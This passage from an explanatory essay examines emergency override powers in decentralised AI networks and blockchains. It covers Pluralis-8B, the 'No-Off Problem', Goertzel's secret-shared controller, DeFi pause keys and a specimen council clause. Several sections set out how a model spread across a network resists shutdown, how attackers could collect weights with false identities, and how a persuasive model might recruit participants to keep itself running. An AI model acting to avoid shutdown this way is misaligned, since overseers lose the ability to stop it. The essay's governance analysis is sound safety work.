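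Pluralis-8B was a large test of part of this idea. Avraham and colleagues cut the model into seven consecutive parts and gave each contributor's machine one of them. Programs called trainers sent each piece of text through machines holding each part in order, then sent corrections back in reverse order. The trainers had information about the whole route but held no weights. The 330 contributor machines achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of a conventional data centre.

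Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever has the full weights, but for this run that is convincing only for the contributors. Pluralis's machines regularly saved the model's parts to cloud storage so newcomers could download them, and whoever controlled that storage could presumably have assembled the whole model. Pluralis also ran the program that admitted participants, and only its machines averaged the different copies of each part. Dissenters could have copied the published code, but without the saved parts they would have had to restart training from random weights.

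A contributor could also try to collect all the parts by repeatedly leaving and rejoining under new names. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of success as roughly (*p* × *R* × *T*)^*S*, where *p* is the attacker's share of the machines, *R* the number of copies of each part, *T* the number of time steps and *S* the number of parts. With 1 per cent of the machines and ten copies of each part, success becomes likely after about ten steps.

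Their defence is to keep changing the parts so that copies taken at different times do not fit together. Suppose the first part of a tiny model multiplies its input by 6 and the second part multiplies the result by 2, so the whole model multiplies by 12. The network picks a random number, say 3, then multiplies the first part by it and divides the second part by it. The parts are now 18 and ⅔, and the model still multiplies by 12. Someone who combined the old first part with the new second part would get a model that multiplies by 6 × ⅔, or 4. The real method uses large random matrices instead of a single number, and the machines discard each matrix after using it.

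In tests, 10,000 such changes left a model's predictions almost unchanged, and a change every 30 seconds slowed its responses by about 3 per cent. When the researchers joined parts from different times, the combined model performed about as badly as an untrained one. Repairing it took at least 60 per cent of the computing needed to train from scratch. These tests used small models on a single machine, and a cleverer repair method might need less computing. The protection also weakens as the number of copies of each part grows, but a network needs spare copies because participants' machines keep dropping out.

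A collective fork is still possible under this method. All the parts fit together at any given moment, so a group that held every part could leave together and keep the model running. Its members would first have to find one another, which is difficult if the network hides which part each machine holds. This would be much harder for one thief than for a large, well-organised group of dissenters.

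### The No-Off Problem

The same design makes it hard for one person to switch a model off. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, called this the main new risk of protocol models. A few people can cut the power to a company's data centre, but a model spread across a network keeps running as long as the remaining machines can hold it. Stopping it would require all the participants to withdraw at about the same time. They would lose income by doing so, and the more capable the model, the more they would lose. Newcomers could replace anyone who left, and a persuasive enough model might recruit some of them itself.

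Long suggests that in an emergency, outsiders could sabotage training on a network that checks only a sample of participants' work and takes a deposit from anyone it catches cheating. They would submit bad updates until the training failed, accepting the loss of many deposits. This would no longer work if checking became easy and nearly perfect, and people might then have to cut communications physically. Sabotaging the updates would also not stop a finished model from answering questions.

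Long overstates the difficulty of shutting down a model in one respect, because a model split into parts stops working when any one part disappears. Suppose 70 people run a model, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing to stop. If each holds a full copy, the chance that every copy goes offline is about 0.06 per cent. If the model is split into seven parts with ten holders each, the chance that at least one part loses all its holders is about 95 per cent. However, anyone with a saved copy of the missing part could restart the model, so an effective shutdown also needs cooperation from whoever controls the saved copies.

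Pluralis could have stopped the Pluralis-8B training run. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run was not decentralised, although their goal is a system that needs no central organiser. According to Pluralis Research's *What is Agora?*, a September 2026 test with a 13-billion-parameter model removed one central element by letting participants' machines pass work directly to one another.

The seriousness of the problem depends partly on how large these networks grow. Long argues that paid participants could assemble far more computing than any company. In 2022 Bitcoin miners used about 17 gigawatts of electricity, while the 350,000 processors that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would use 0.24 gigawatts. Epoch AI instead compares the cost of the equipment and finds that Bitcoin's is worth about $30 billion, roughly the price of one gigawatt-scale AI data centre. That would be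 enough to train a frontier model, but it does not support Long's prediction of networks that dwarf the companies.

Kryś and colleagues see a bigger problem in networks that share the work of running models. They argue that released weights alone do not spread a capability widely, because serving a large model to many people takes specialised computers, usually in data centres where governments can intervene. A network that divided this work among its participants would remove that point of control, and they knew of no clear solution. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps growing, governments could lose the ability to detect frontier training runs within a decade.

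Long nevertheless concludes that protocol models would reduce risk overall, because everyone could see how the network trained them, no single company would control them, and nobody could take a private copy and remove its safeguards. Long and colleagues weaken this case in their 2026 paper, where they admit that their method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help someone run a harmful service "without fear of takedown". They suggest that a varied group of participants monitor the model and publish the results. This would help people notice a problem, but the group would still need some way to act on it.

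### When should users be able to take the model?

Suppose Tarn's keyholders order the network to stop using version 9 of its model. They may have found that the model helps people break into hospital computers, or they may dislike what it tells customers about them. In both cases, people who want to keep using version 9 need a copy of its weights, and no software can limit that copy to those with a good reason to object to the order.

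Let *q* be the chance that an order to stop a model is abusive, *B* the loss that users avoid by leaving with the model when it is, and *H* the harm that the copied model does when the order was justified. If people are equally likely to fork in both cases, letting them copy the model is worthwhile when:

*q* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *H*, which means *q* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

If *B* is $200 million, the answer depends heavily on how dangerous the model is.

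| Harm if people keep running a model that deserved to be stopped | How likely abuse must be before copying is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| $20 million | 9% |
| $200 million | 50% |
| $2 billion | 91% |

*H* should include only the harm that the copy adds. If criminals can already download an equally capable model, stopping version 9 protects hardly anyone. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised AI by this marginal risk. By that test, there is a good case for letting users copy the models that decentralised networks produce today. Covenant-72B performs about as well as a model Meta released in 2023, so stopping it would deny criminals very little.

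The case for allowing forks would be much weaker for a model near the frontier, particularly one that could help somebody make a biological weapon. Publication is also permanent, and people may later find more dangerous uses for an old model. Before training a model, networks therefore need to decide whether to allow copying, because a ban would come too late once participants have the weights.

### Goertzel's network that is hard to fork

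Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who is building a decentralised network with colleagues at SingularityNET, wants to make it impossible to steal a network's dangerous abilities. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, to run on ordinary computers in many places, so governments would have no small group of data centres to control. He thinks the main danger would be someone who copied the system, removed its beneficial goals and ran it alone. To prevent this, he would make the whole network far more capable than any part that a person could steal.

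Some of this advantage would come from the network's size. A fork could copy the code but would lose the other participants, their reputations and their growing shared knowledge. Goertzel accepts that a determined government might rebuild enough of this to catch up. His *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2* (2026) therefore adds a second defence, which protects the part of the system that chooses what to think about next.

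Goertzel's system reasons in steps, and at each step it must choose the next from a huge number of possibilities. The part that chooses, called inference control, learns from choices that worked before in fields as different as biology and finance, and combines those lessons into general ones. A copy that had learned from only one field would choose less well. But a thief could copy the finished controller, so Goertzel would never store it in one place.

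The network would instead split the controller by secret sharing. To share the number 42 among three machines, someone could give them 17, 90 and −65, which add up to it. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so that any two shares reveal nothing about the total. The machines can also calculate with secrets they cannot see. If they hold 3, −20 and 27 as shares of a second secret, 10, each machine can add its own two shares. The results, 20, 70 and −38, add up to 52, the sum of the two secrets. Goertzel would use a more elaborate version of this method, called secure multiparty computation, to reveal only the next step and not the controller.

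The design must prevent an attacker with a given budget and amount of time from extracting enough to make a separate system that could cause a catastrophe. The network as a whole can be well above that level of capability. Spreading the data across machines is not enough, because a task may involve many machines but depend on only one. Goertzel therefore requires that important reasoning fail if enough of the participating machines are missing. Which machines must cooperate would depend on the task. A dangerous question about biology might need trusted machines with knowledge of biology, chemistry, security and ethics, as well as independent validators and a vote by the network's governors. A harmless question might need no special permission.

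This kind of cryptography is slow, so only the most valuable choices would go through the protected layer, and most reasoning would happen without it. Goertzel argues that the network need not become much less intelligent, because when several methods of reasoning are almost equally good, it can choose the one that is hardest to steal. This works only if at least one of the good methods is hard to steal. Goertzel gives reasons to expect this but has not yet shown it in a working system, and describes the mathematics as just getting started.

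Goertzel is open about how the protection could fail:

- Someone could watch the network's answers for a long time and train an imitation. The network could limit and audit questions, and its controller would have to keep changing faster than the imitation could learn.
- A large enough group of corrupt participants could use the controller or reconstruct it. One person might create that group with false identities.
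- A new network would have little protection, because it would not yet have accumulated the experience that makes its controller hard to replace.
- A single debugging file that recorded the controller in readable form could undo all the other precautions.

An attacker may not need to match the whole network. Goertzel worries that a system with a tenth of the network's general intelligence might be enough to design a biological weapon.

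Another objection is that these defences work equally well against users with a good reason to leave. Goertzel acknowledges that large token holders could capture such a network's governance and that nobody has solved this problem. If they did, honest users could copy the public code and knowledge but not the controller that made the network worth using. The original network's size and shared knowledge, which were meant to defeat a criminal's fork, would also defeat theirs.

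They would have another way to resist, because they could refuse to take part in the computation. If any *t* of *n* machines can operate the controller, *t* machines can leave with it and *n* − *t* + 1 can stop it. With 100 machines:

| Machines needed to run the controller | Machines that can leave with it | Machines that can stop it by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | 34 | 67 |
| 51 | 51 | 50 |
| 67 | 67 | 34 |
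| 90 | 90 | 11 |

A higher threshold makes the controller harder to steal or fork but easier to stop. Secret sharing could therefore ease the No-Off Problem by giving a minority an off switch instead of a way to fork. The minority could also abuse that power. With 100 participants and a threshold of 90, any 11 could threaten to stop the controller unless the other 89 met their demands, and an attacker could gain the same power by registering 11 false identities.

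### Four possible compromises

A network could **let users copy its records but not its dangerous capabilities**. Tarn's users could take their balances, reputations and an ordinary model to the fork, while a protein-design tool stayed in a protected layer like Goertzel's. The machines that held shares of the tool would enforce the limit by rejecting requests from the fork. The limit would fail if someone trained an imitation of the tool, or if the ordinary model turned out to be dangerous. Hu and Rong observe that people can use weights for tasks their creators never anticipated. The keyholders could also make a fork worthless by classifying everything useful as dangerous, so someone else would have to make that classification, preferably before any dispute.

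**Forks could inherit safety duties** through the network's licence, which might require them to test new models, report accidents and keep a working pause. Courts could enforce these terms, and exchanges and cloud companies could refuse to serve forks that broke them. Hu and Rong explain why such rules often fail in decentralised AI. A regulator must be able to detect the violation, identify someone responsible and exercise authority over that person, who must in turn be able to change the system. An anonymous fork running in sealed hardware could meet none of these conditions. Writing the duties into the network's software would not solve this, because anyone who forks it can delete them.

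Safety duties would therefore work best on businesses that need customers and an exchange listing, and worst on criminals. They could also trap the users they were meant to protect. If every fork had to obey the original keyholders' pause, users could not escape those keyholders by moving to a fork. The licence should require a fork to have a pause without dictating who controls that pause.

Tarn could also **delay the release of the weights**, keeping each new model in parts for a year before publishing it. During that year, contributors could charge for access and testers could look for dangers. Equally capable models might be freely available by the time of release. If a foundation held the complete model, users would depend on it to keep its promise to publish, and it could keep finding reasons to wait. If participants held the parts, the holders of any one part could block publication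 by withholding every copy of it. Users who suffered an abuse in the second month of the delay could leave only with an older model. Tarn could let reviewers cancel the release of a dangerous model, but the reviewers would then decide whether anyone could leave with a new model.

Independent custodians could keep a full copy of the model and give it to a fork if they found that the keyholders had abused their power. Three universities in different countries might do this under a legally enforceable contract. If a protocol model kept changing, they would have to save all its parts at the same moment. They could also run the safety tests that participants cannot. Pluralis's cloud storage shows that saving the parts is practical, but Pluralis also ran the network, so it was not an independent custodian.

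Every extra copy of the model is another target for thieves. If each university had a 2 per cent chance of a break-in each year, as in the earlier example of keyholders, three full copies would give thieves a 5.9 per cent chance of getting the model. If the universities split one copy so that any two could reconstruct it, the chance would fall to about 0.12 per cent. Users would lose little access. If each university had a 90 per cent chance of responding to a justified request, requests would succeed 97.2 per cent of the time with the split copy, compared with 99.9 per cent with three full copies.

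Those figures depend on the universities acting independently, but one government might persuade or compel two of them to refuse. The universities could also misjudge a dispute and release a dangerous model to the wrong people. They would need funding from someone other than the keyholders, because they would be responsible for letting the keyholders' critics leave.

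## Should a protocol's founding specification include an override key?

Founders have to settle most of these questions before launch, when they know least about what will go wrong. Hu and Rong relate this to the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology is easiest to control before anyone understands its effects. They argue that in decentralised AI, the protocol's designers bear the burden of foresight.

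Founders should at least write down who may act in an emergency and what those people may do, even if the answer is "nobody". Whether they should also create a key depends mainly on its powers. The case for a key is good if it can only trigger a pause that ends automatically, weaker if it can freeze accounts, and poor if it gives root access.

| Choice at launch | Who acts in an emergency | Example |
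|---|---|---|
| No key | Whoever can persuade the validators | Ethereum after the theft from The DAO |
| A founders' key that expires | The founding team, until a set date | Balancer's early pools |
| A permanent council with limited powers | A few signers, within written limits | Curve's Emergency DAO |
| A vote | Validators or members | Maker's shutdown module |

### No key

If the specification leaves out an override key, thieves have no key to steal and courts have no signers to compel. Anyone who wants an exception has to argue for it openly and persuade validators to install new software, so only rescues with wide support are likely to happen. But nobody is ready to act in the first hours of a theft, when the thief does most of the damage.

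Critics reply that somebody can always intervene, so a specification without a key leaves that power in place without rules. Schneider's *Constitutional agents for online governance* describes a similar pattern in online communities, which it calls "implicit feudalism". Running a server takes expertise, and power gradually moves to people who have that expertise or employ those who do. Bittensor's halt in July 2024 fits this description. No account of the episode mentions a rule limiting how long the foundation could keep its firewall in place.

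But even with a written rule, people can keep powers that the rules don't mention. Bittensor's planned voting system, for example, would not cover the firewall. Schneider describes Social.coop, a cooperative social media server whose technical team is supposed to carry out the members' decisions but sometimes does so very slowly or not at all. Writing a power down also makes it easier to use, because the signers and tools are already in place.

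The critics' argument is therefore strongest for small networks. On Tarn, any four validators can already do whatever they like, so users would be wrong to think that leaving out a key protects them. On a network with several hundred independent validators, an override is hard enough to improvise that leaving out a key does protect users.

### A founders' key that expires

New code is most likely to fail early, and its authors understand it best, so many founders keep an emergency power for a short time and promise to give it up. Balancer's *Emergency Pause* describes such a power over version 2 of the Balancer exchange. For three months, Balancer's multisig could stop all trading, but users could still withdraw their money. After that, nobody could pause the system, which Balancer then described as "unstoppable".

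The weakness of this arrangement is that reaching a certain date does not make code safe. Balancer gave some later pools a six-month window, and in 2023 a hacker attacked one group of its pools. Balancer's 2024 proposal, *Payload PR*, concluded that being able to pause all the affected pools could have prevented any losses. Balancer then launched version 6 of its stable pools with a four-year window.

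This did not help the version 5 pools, because their pause window had already closed and nobody had the power to reopen it. Many people left their money there, and ForkLog reports that these pools were hit hardest in the November 2025 attack, while the pause still worked on version 6. The attackers took about $128 million in all, according to Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025).

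Elem and Talmon recommend that the power to pause expire only after the code has passed security milestones, such as a mathematical proof that it works as specified or a long bug-bounty programme with no critical findings. That is better than a fixed date, but it might not have saved version 5, because some of the industry's most prominent security firms had already audited Balancer's code, according to DL News' *Balancer hacker loses $20m after StakeWise uses loophole to take back funds*. It may be safer to keep the power to pause for as long as people have money in the code, and let only the founders' wider powers expire.

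A long-lived pause has its own risks. Balancer warned that outsiders might coerce its governance into pausing pools and removing everyone else's right to restart them. A pause ends automatically within about six months of the pause window closing, but until the window closes, the keyholders can reset this time limit by lifting the pause and imposing it again in one transaction.

### A permanent council with limited powers

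A council can still act years after launch, and users can see from its written limits what it cannot do. Curve's Emergency DAO can stop the issue of new tokens and pause the reserve that supports the price of Curve's stablecoin, but it cannot freeze deposits or withdrawals. This limit prevents the council from trapping anyone's savings, but also from stopping a thief's withdrawal. Elem and Talmon credit the Emergency DAO with managing the response to a $62 million theft in July 2023.

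Balancer copied the idea of a council with narrow emergency powers, but according to its *Emergency subDAO*, a separate Treasury Council can override critical infrastructure. Limiting the emergency council does little to protect users if the Treasury Council keeps that wider power.

The organisation that governs ENS, a system of readable names for Ethereum addresses, gave its security council an even narrower power. ENS DAO's *[EP 6.45] [Social] Renewal of the Security Council* explains that any four of the council's eight members can cancel a malicious proposal that has passed a vote but not yet taken effect, but they cannot propose anything. No four members come from the same jurisdiction, so no single country can compel enough of them to act.

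The ENS council's power was due to end on 24 July 2026, when anyone could switch it off. In June members approved a two-year renewal in principle, with a binding vote to follow. Under the new contract, only a member vote can extend the term. The end date matters because the council could presumably cancel a proposal to abolish it, but it cannot stop its term from expiring.

The staking service Lido set no end date for its emergency system as a whole, but it limits each use. Under Lido's *CircuitBreaker*, a committee can pause a program assigned to it only once, and then needs a full vote to regain that power. The committee cannot choose how long a pause lasts or end it early. Lido set the initial length at 21 days: about ten for two consecutive votes, at least four for a compulsory delay and seven for analysis. Each committee must also send a "heartbeat" signal at least once a year, or it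 loses its power and cannot restore it.

An emergency power may exist without anyone having designed it, as happened at StakeWise. Its members' organisation owned the contracts for two StakeWise tokens, so it could appoint accounts with the power to create and destroy those tokens. DL News calls this a loophole. After the Balancer attack, seven signers used the loophole to recover the stolen tokens, then restored the original settings. The team said this first use of its emergency powers should also be the last.

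StakeWise's *[SWIP-37] Renounce osETH & osGNO Token Contract Ownership From the DAO Address* proposed giving up ownership of both token contracts. The emergency signers would remain, but only to block malicious transactions. DefiLlama records that the vote closed on 12 December 2025 with 100 per cent in favour. The proposal delayed the change for one of the tokens because StakeWise needed ownership of its contract to launch a new product. Without ownership, StakeWise could not repeat its $20 million rescue.

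Giving users time to leave before an upgrade also limits a council's power. L2BEAT, a site that assesses networks built on top of Ethereum, introduced ratings in 2023 that took this into account. The middle rating required that users have at least 7 days to withdraw before an unwanted upgrade by anyone other than a security council. The top rating required 30 days, and a council could skip the wait only for faults that could be proved on the ledger.

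### A validator or member vote

A vote has the strongest claim to represent the people it affects. *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* by Talmon and Elem (2026) describes one of the most elaborate voting systems, used by the large blockchain Cardano. Cardano has a written constitution and a seven-member committee that checks whether proposals comply with it. Five members must approve a proposal, and members serve for about a year. Token holders' representatives and the operators who produce blocks can remove the whole committee by a vote of no confidence.

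These checks take time. Approved changes take effect only at the boundaries between five-day periods. If a vote of no confidence succeeds, every proposal that needs the committee's approval must wait for a new committee. If a theft happened during that wait, the network could not use its emergency procedure.

MakerDAO, now called Sky, tried to give a minority of its members a way to shut the system down. Sky's *Emergency Shutdown* explains that members could deposit MKR tokens in a module, and once the deposits reached a threshold, anyone could trigger a shutdown. This was partly a defence against a malicious majority. To discourage frivolous use, depositors permanently lost their tokens, though if the majority was malicious, they could hope to get them back by starting a fork.

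The majority could also switch the module off. If members deposited tokens openly, their opponents could disable the module before the deposits reached the threshold, so Sky advised members to organise in secret first. Honest members had a reason to disable it too, since a hostile minority might be using it to destroy a healthy system.

The threshold rose over time. MakerDAO's *Raise the ESM Minimum Threshold* (2022) proposed raising it from 100,000 to 150,000 MKR, and MakerDAO's *Emergency Shutdown Module* later listed a threshold of 500,000 MKR, with only 0.001306 MKR deposited. A proposal by Sky (2025) then disabled the module by setting the threshold to infinity. The module may have deterred an abusive majority even with so little deposited, but a minority's emergency power is weak if the majority can remove it at any time.

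Votes can also be fast. In February 2025, Sky's *Out-of-Schedule Executive Vote* (2025) asked members to change the rules for borrowing against MKR and to shorten the delay before approved changes take effect. The stated aim was to protect Sky from "potential governance attacks". Blockworks' *Emergency Sky proposal sparks governance debate* reports that members approved it swiftly, and calls it a "strategic voting maneuver" by Sky's founder, Rune Christensen. A token vote can probably move this quickly only when a few large holders can decide it. Such a vote offers little more protection than a small council, which would at least have written limits.

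### What constitutions say about emergencies

Elem and Talmon describe two ways democracies handle emergencies. The legislature can pass a temporary law for a particular crisis, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic, or the state can declare an emergency that activates powers prepared in advance. An improvised fork resembles the temporary law, because people decide what to do once they know the facts. A council with a key is more like the declared emergency. It is faster, but the protocol's founders have to guess which powers the council will need.

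States have traditionally justified declaring an emergency as a way to end a threat and restore the ordinary order. Roman dictators received their powers on this basis. Under Poland's rules, which reflect the same idea, emergency measures must be a last resort, proportionate and aimed at the threat, and officials have no implied powers. Israel's emergency regulations apply "only to the extent warranted by the state of emergency".

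The ban on implied powers is especially useful for a network because software can enforce it. In April 2026, Arbitrum's council moved the stolen ether to another address and called this a freeze. If a specification allowed only freezing, software could reject any instruction that moved a balance. Proportionality is harder to automate, because a program can check that the council has frozen 40 accounts, but a person has to judge whether freezing four would have been enough.

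Another safeguard is to separate the people who declare an emergency from those who use the powers. In Rome, the Senate authorised a dictatorship and somebody else served as dictator. Lucas Assis, an independent researcher, proposes a version of this for advanced AI. Two bodies would each need a two-thirds majority to declare an emergency, and everyone who voted in favour would give up their official roles until a review. The system would then give a randomly chosen person a key that worked for 72 hours and could not be used to extend that period or change the charter.

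Assis is too optimistic in arguing that these limits would make the keyholder's character irrelevant. Software can cancel the key after 72 hours, but a file that the holder leaked in the first hour stays public. Sulla and Caesar also held the office of dictator under formal rules, which failed when powerful people stopped respecting them. Nobody has tested the proposal, and Assis has not yet set the thresholds for declaring an emergency.

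Temporary powers in networks tend to persist, as Israel's state of emergency has since 1948. The argument for renewal in the ENS proposal was that the original threat had not changed, and the new contract made later renewals easier. Lido replaced its *GateSeals*, yearly pause buttons that expired even if nobody pressed them, with a permanent system. Both decisions were reasonable, since the danger of theft does not end after a year. An expiry date is therefore unlikely to end an emergency power that people find useful, but it does make them vote on it again.

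### Four conditions for a legitimate override

Hu and Rong argue that rules built into a network's software need to meet four ethical conditions: legitimacy, contestability, transparency and non-domination. They apply these conditions to protocols in general, but each raises a practical question about an override key.

**Legitimacy** requires that the people subject to a power have some part in authorising it. A founders' key starts with little legitimacy, because the founders appoint themselves before there are any members. A later vote can add legitimacy, although a vote weighted by tokens leaves out people who use the network without owning much of it. On Tarn, customers and the people whose data trained the model might have no say.

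**Contestability** means that people can challenge and change the rules, such as through upgrades, forks or sunset clauses. It is a reason to avoid permanent code as well as permanent keyholders. Nobody controlled Balancer's version 5 pools, so users could not vote to protect them when they turned out to be unsafe.

Transparency requires more than publishing the code. Hu and Rong ask for a readable account of a protocol's values and trade-offs, so a specification should state which thefts the council could not stop and whose transactions a pause would delay.

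The most demanding condition is **non-domination**, an idea from republican political theory. A person is dominated if somebody can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if they never do. A root key fails this condition from launch, however honest its holders are. So does the unwritten power of validators when there are only a few of them. A pause that has a fixed end, leaves withdrawals open and is independently reviewed comes much closer to passing.

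### Does the EU AI Act require a stop button?

Founders may also face a legal duty to provide a way to stop an AI system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and organisations that use them must assign competent people to do so. Where appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. Article 14 does not require a power to freeze accounts or reverse transactions.

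A company that sold a recruitment tool built on Tarn's model would probably be the tool's provider. It could comply by adding a switch that disconnected the tool from Tarn. A key that paused the whole network would go much further than necessary, because it would also stop every other customer's agents.

It is much less clear whether anyone would owe this duty for the network itself. Hu and Rong point out that the Act presupposes an identifiable provider, and even its exemptions for open-source AI do not address pseudonymous developers or agents that support themselves. If nobody controls a network, a regulator may have nobody to instruct. Creating a key would give the regulator named people who could carry out an order. Founders would disagree about whether that is a reason to include a key or to leave it out.

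### A specimen clause

The following clause gives Tarn a council with limited powers. It assumes that Tarn's members own credits and vote in proportion to them.

1. **Permitted actions.** The council may pause one function of the network or all transactions, freeze named accounts, or withdraw a model version's official status so that the previous version becomes official again. It may not move credits or change software. No account has root access.
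2. **Grounds.** The council may act only on evidence of theft, counterfeiting, tampering with the official model, or a model's ability to cause serious physical harm. It must choose the narrowest action that would contain the danger.
3. **Signers.** Three of the council's five members must sign. The founders and their employees may hold only one seat, and no three members may share an employer or a country.
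4. **Duration.** An action ends after 14 days unless the members have confirmed it, and after 60 days in any case. The council may not repeat it on the same grounds.
5. **Public log.** The ledger immediately shows the target, the grounds, the signing keys and the end date. The council publishes its evidence within seven days.
6. **Ratification.** The members vote between day 7 and day 14. Votes depend on balances seven days before the action, and frozen accounts keep their votes.
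7. **Sunset.** The council's powers end after two years unless the members renew them, for at most two years at a time.
8. **Changes.** The council cannot change this clause or choose its own members. The members can change the clause with two-thirds of the votes cast, after a delay of 30 days and never during an emergency action.
9. **Export.** Validators publish the network's full state every day, even during a pause, and anyone may use it to start a fork.

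A threshold of three of five signers did best in the earlier calculation of theft and response times. The 14-day limit follows Lido's method of adding up the time needed for each step that must happen before a pause ends, here seven days for evidence and seven for the vote.

### A theft

Suppose a thief drains $200,000 a minute from Tarn and three council members freeze the thief's accounts after 75 minutes. Of the $15 million stolen, $9 million has already moved to another blockchain, where the council can't reach it. The other $6 million is still on Tarn. The members confirm the freeze by day 14 and then start an ordinary vote on returning the money.

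The rule on voting balances prevents a thief from using stolen credits to vote against the freeze, because the count relies on balances from a week earlier. A week is long enough to cover even a theft like the one from the Ronin bridge, which nobody noticed for six days.

The definition of a freeze is too loose, though, because the thief could use signed approvals to let an unfrozen address withdraw the money, as on Sonic. Item 1 should require validators to reject every instruction that would reduce a frozen balance, whoever submits it.

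The 60-day limit could also let the thief keep the money. Six months after it acted in the Kelp DAO case, Arbitrum's council secured some of the money stolen from Binance in October 2026, but Binance must wait more than seven weeks for it because of the vote and the compulsory delay. On a similar timetable, Tarn would have about a week to spare, which a court injunction could easily use up. The members, but not the council, should be able to extend a freeze by voting again. This would create another temporary power that could last for years, but each extension would need a majority.

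### A dangerous model

Suppose a tester discovers that version 9 of Tarn's model is good at breaking into hospital computers. Within an hour, three council members withdraw its official status, and agents that follow the ledger go back to version 8. The clause can't stop people who have already downloaded version 9 from using it, or undo break-ins that have already happened. It would be more effective if version 9 ran only in pieces inside the network, because pausing the function that connects the pieces would stop the model.

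Publishing the evidence within seven days could teach criminals how to use version 9. The council could instead give the evidence to outside reviewers and publish it after hospitals had repaired their systems. The members would then have to vote without seeing the evidence, so the result would depend on how much they trusted the reviewers.

Automatic expiry is also more dangerous when an override applies to a model than when it applies to money. If too few members vote to confirm the action, version 9 becomes official again on day 14, although it is as harmful as before. The clause could keep version 8 in place until members vote to restore version 9. But then the council could remove a harmless model it disliked, and the model would stay out of use unless somebody organised a successful vote.

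The original wording already allows some abuse of this kind. If Tarn released a new version every 30 days, the council could block each one for 14 days, or almost half the time, without winning a vote. The ban on repeating an action would not prevent this, because the council could give new grounds for each version. One remedy would be to replace any member who signed two actions that voters rejected.

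### A founder's attempted seizure

Suppose Tarn's founder owns 30 per cent of the credits, controls one council member and persuades another to help. Two signatures are too few to use the emergency powers. Even if a third member joined them and the three froze the accounts of the founder's critics, the critics could still vote to end the freeze.

The founder would do better to change the clause through an ordinary vote. Item 8 requires two-thirds of the votes cast, so the founder's 30 per cent of the credits is enough if holders of no more than 15 per cent vote against. The other members own the remaining 70 per cent, so the founder could win alone if about four-fifths of their credits did not vote.

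Requiring two-thirds of all credits would prevent this, but the founder could then block almost any change by not voting, because the other members would need about 95 per cent of their credits to reach the threshold. A better rule might require two-thirds of the votes cast and the support of at least 40 per cent of all credits. The founder could not reach 40 per cent alone, but the other members could reach it without the founder. This rule would still fail if the founder bought or borrowed another 10 per cent and turnout was low.

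An ENS-style power to cancel malicious proposals would help the council resist such a vote, but it would also let the council block honest attempts to reform the council itself. The sunset in item 7 would eventually solve that problem, but a patient founder could also use it to get rid of a council that stood in the way.

The clause fails if the founder persuades four of Tarn's five validators to install software without it. They could then restore root access, and the council's signatures would have no effect. The critics would be protected only by item 9, which lets them fork the network from the last state published before the change. That state would include their balances but only a fingerprint of the official model, so if the founder's company held the only complete copy of the weights, the fork would have to start with a different model.
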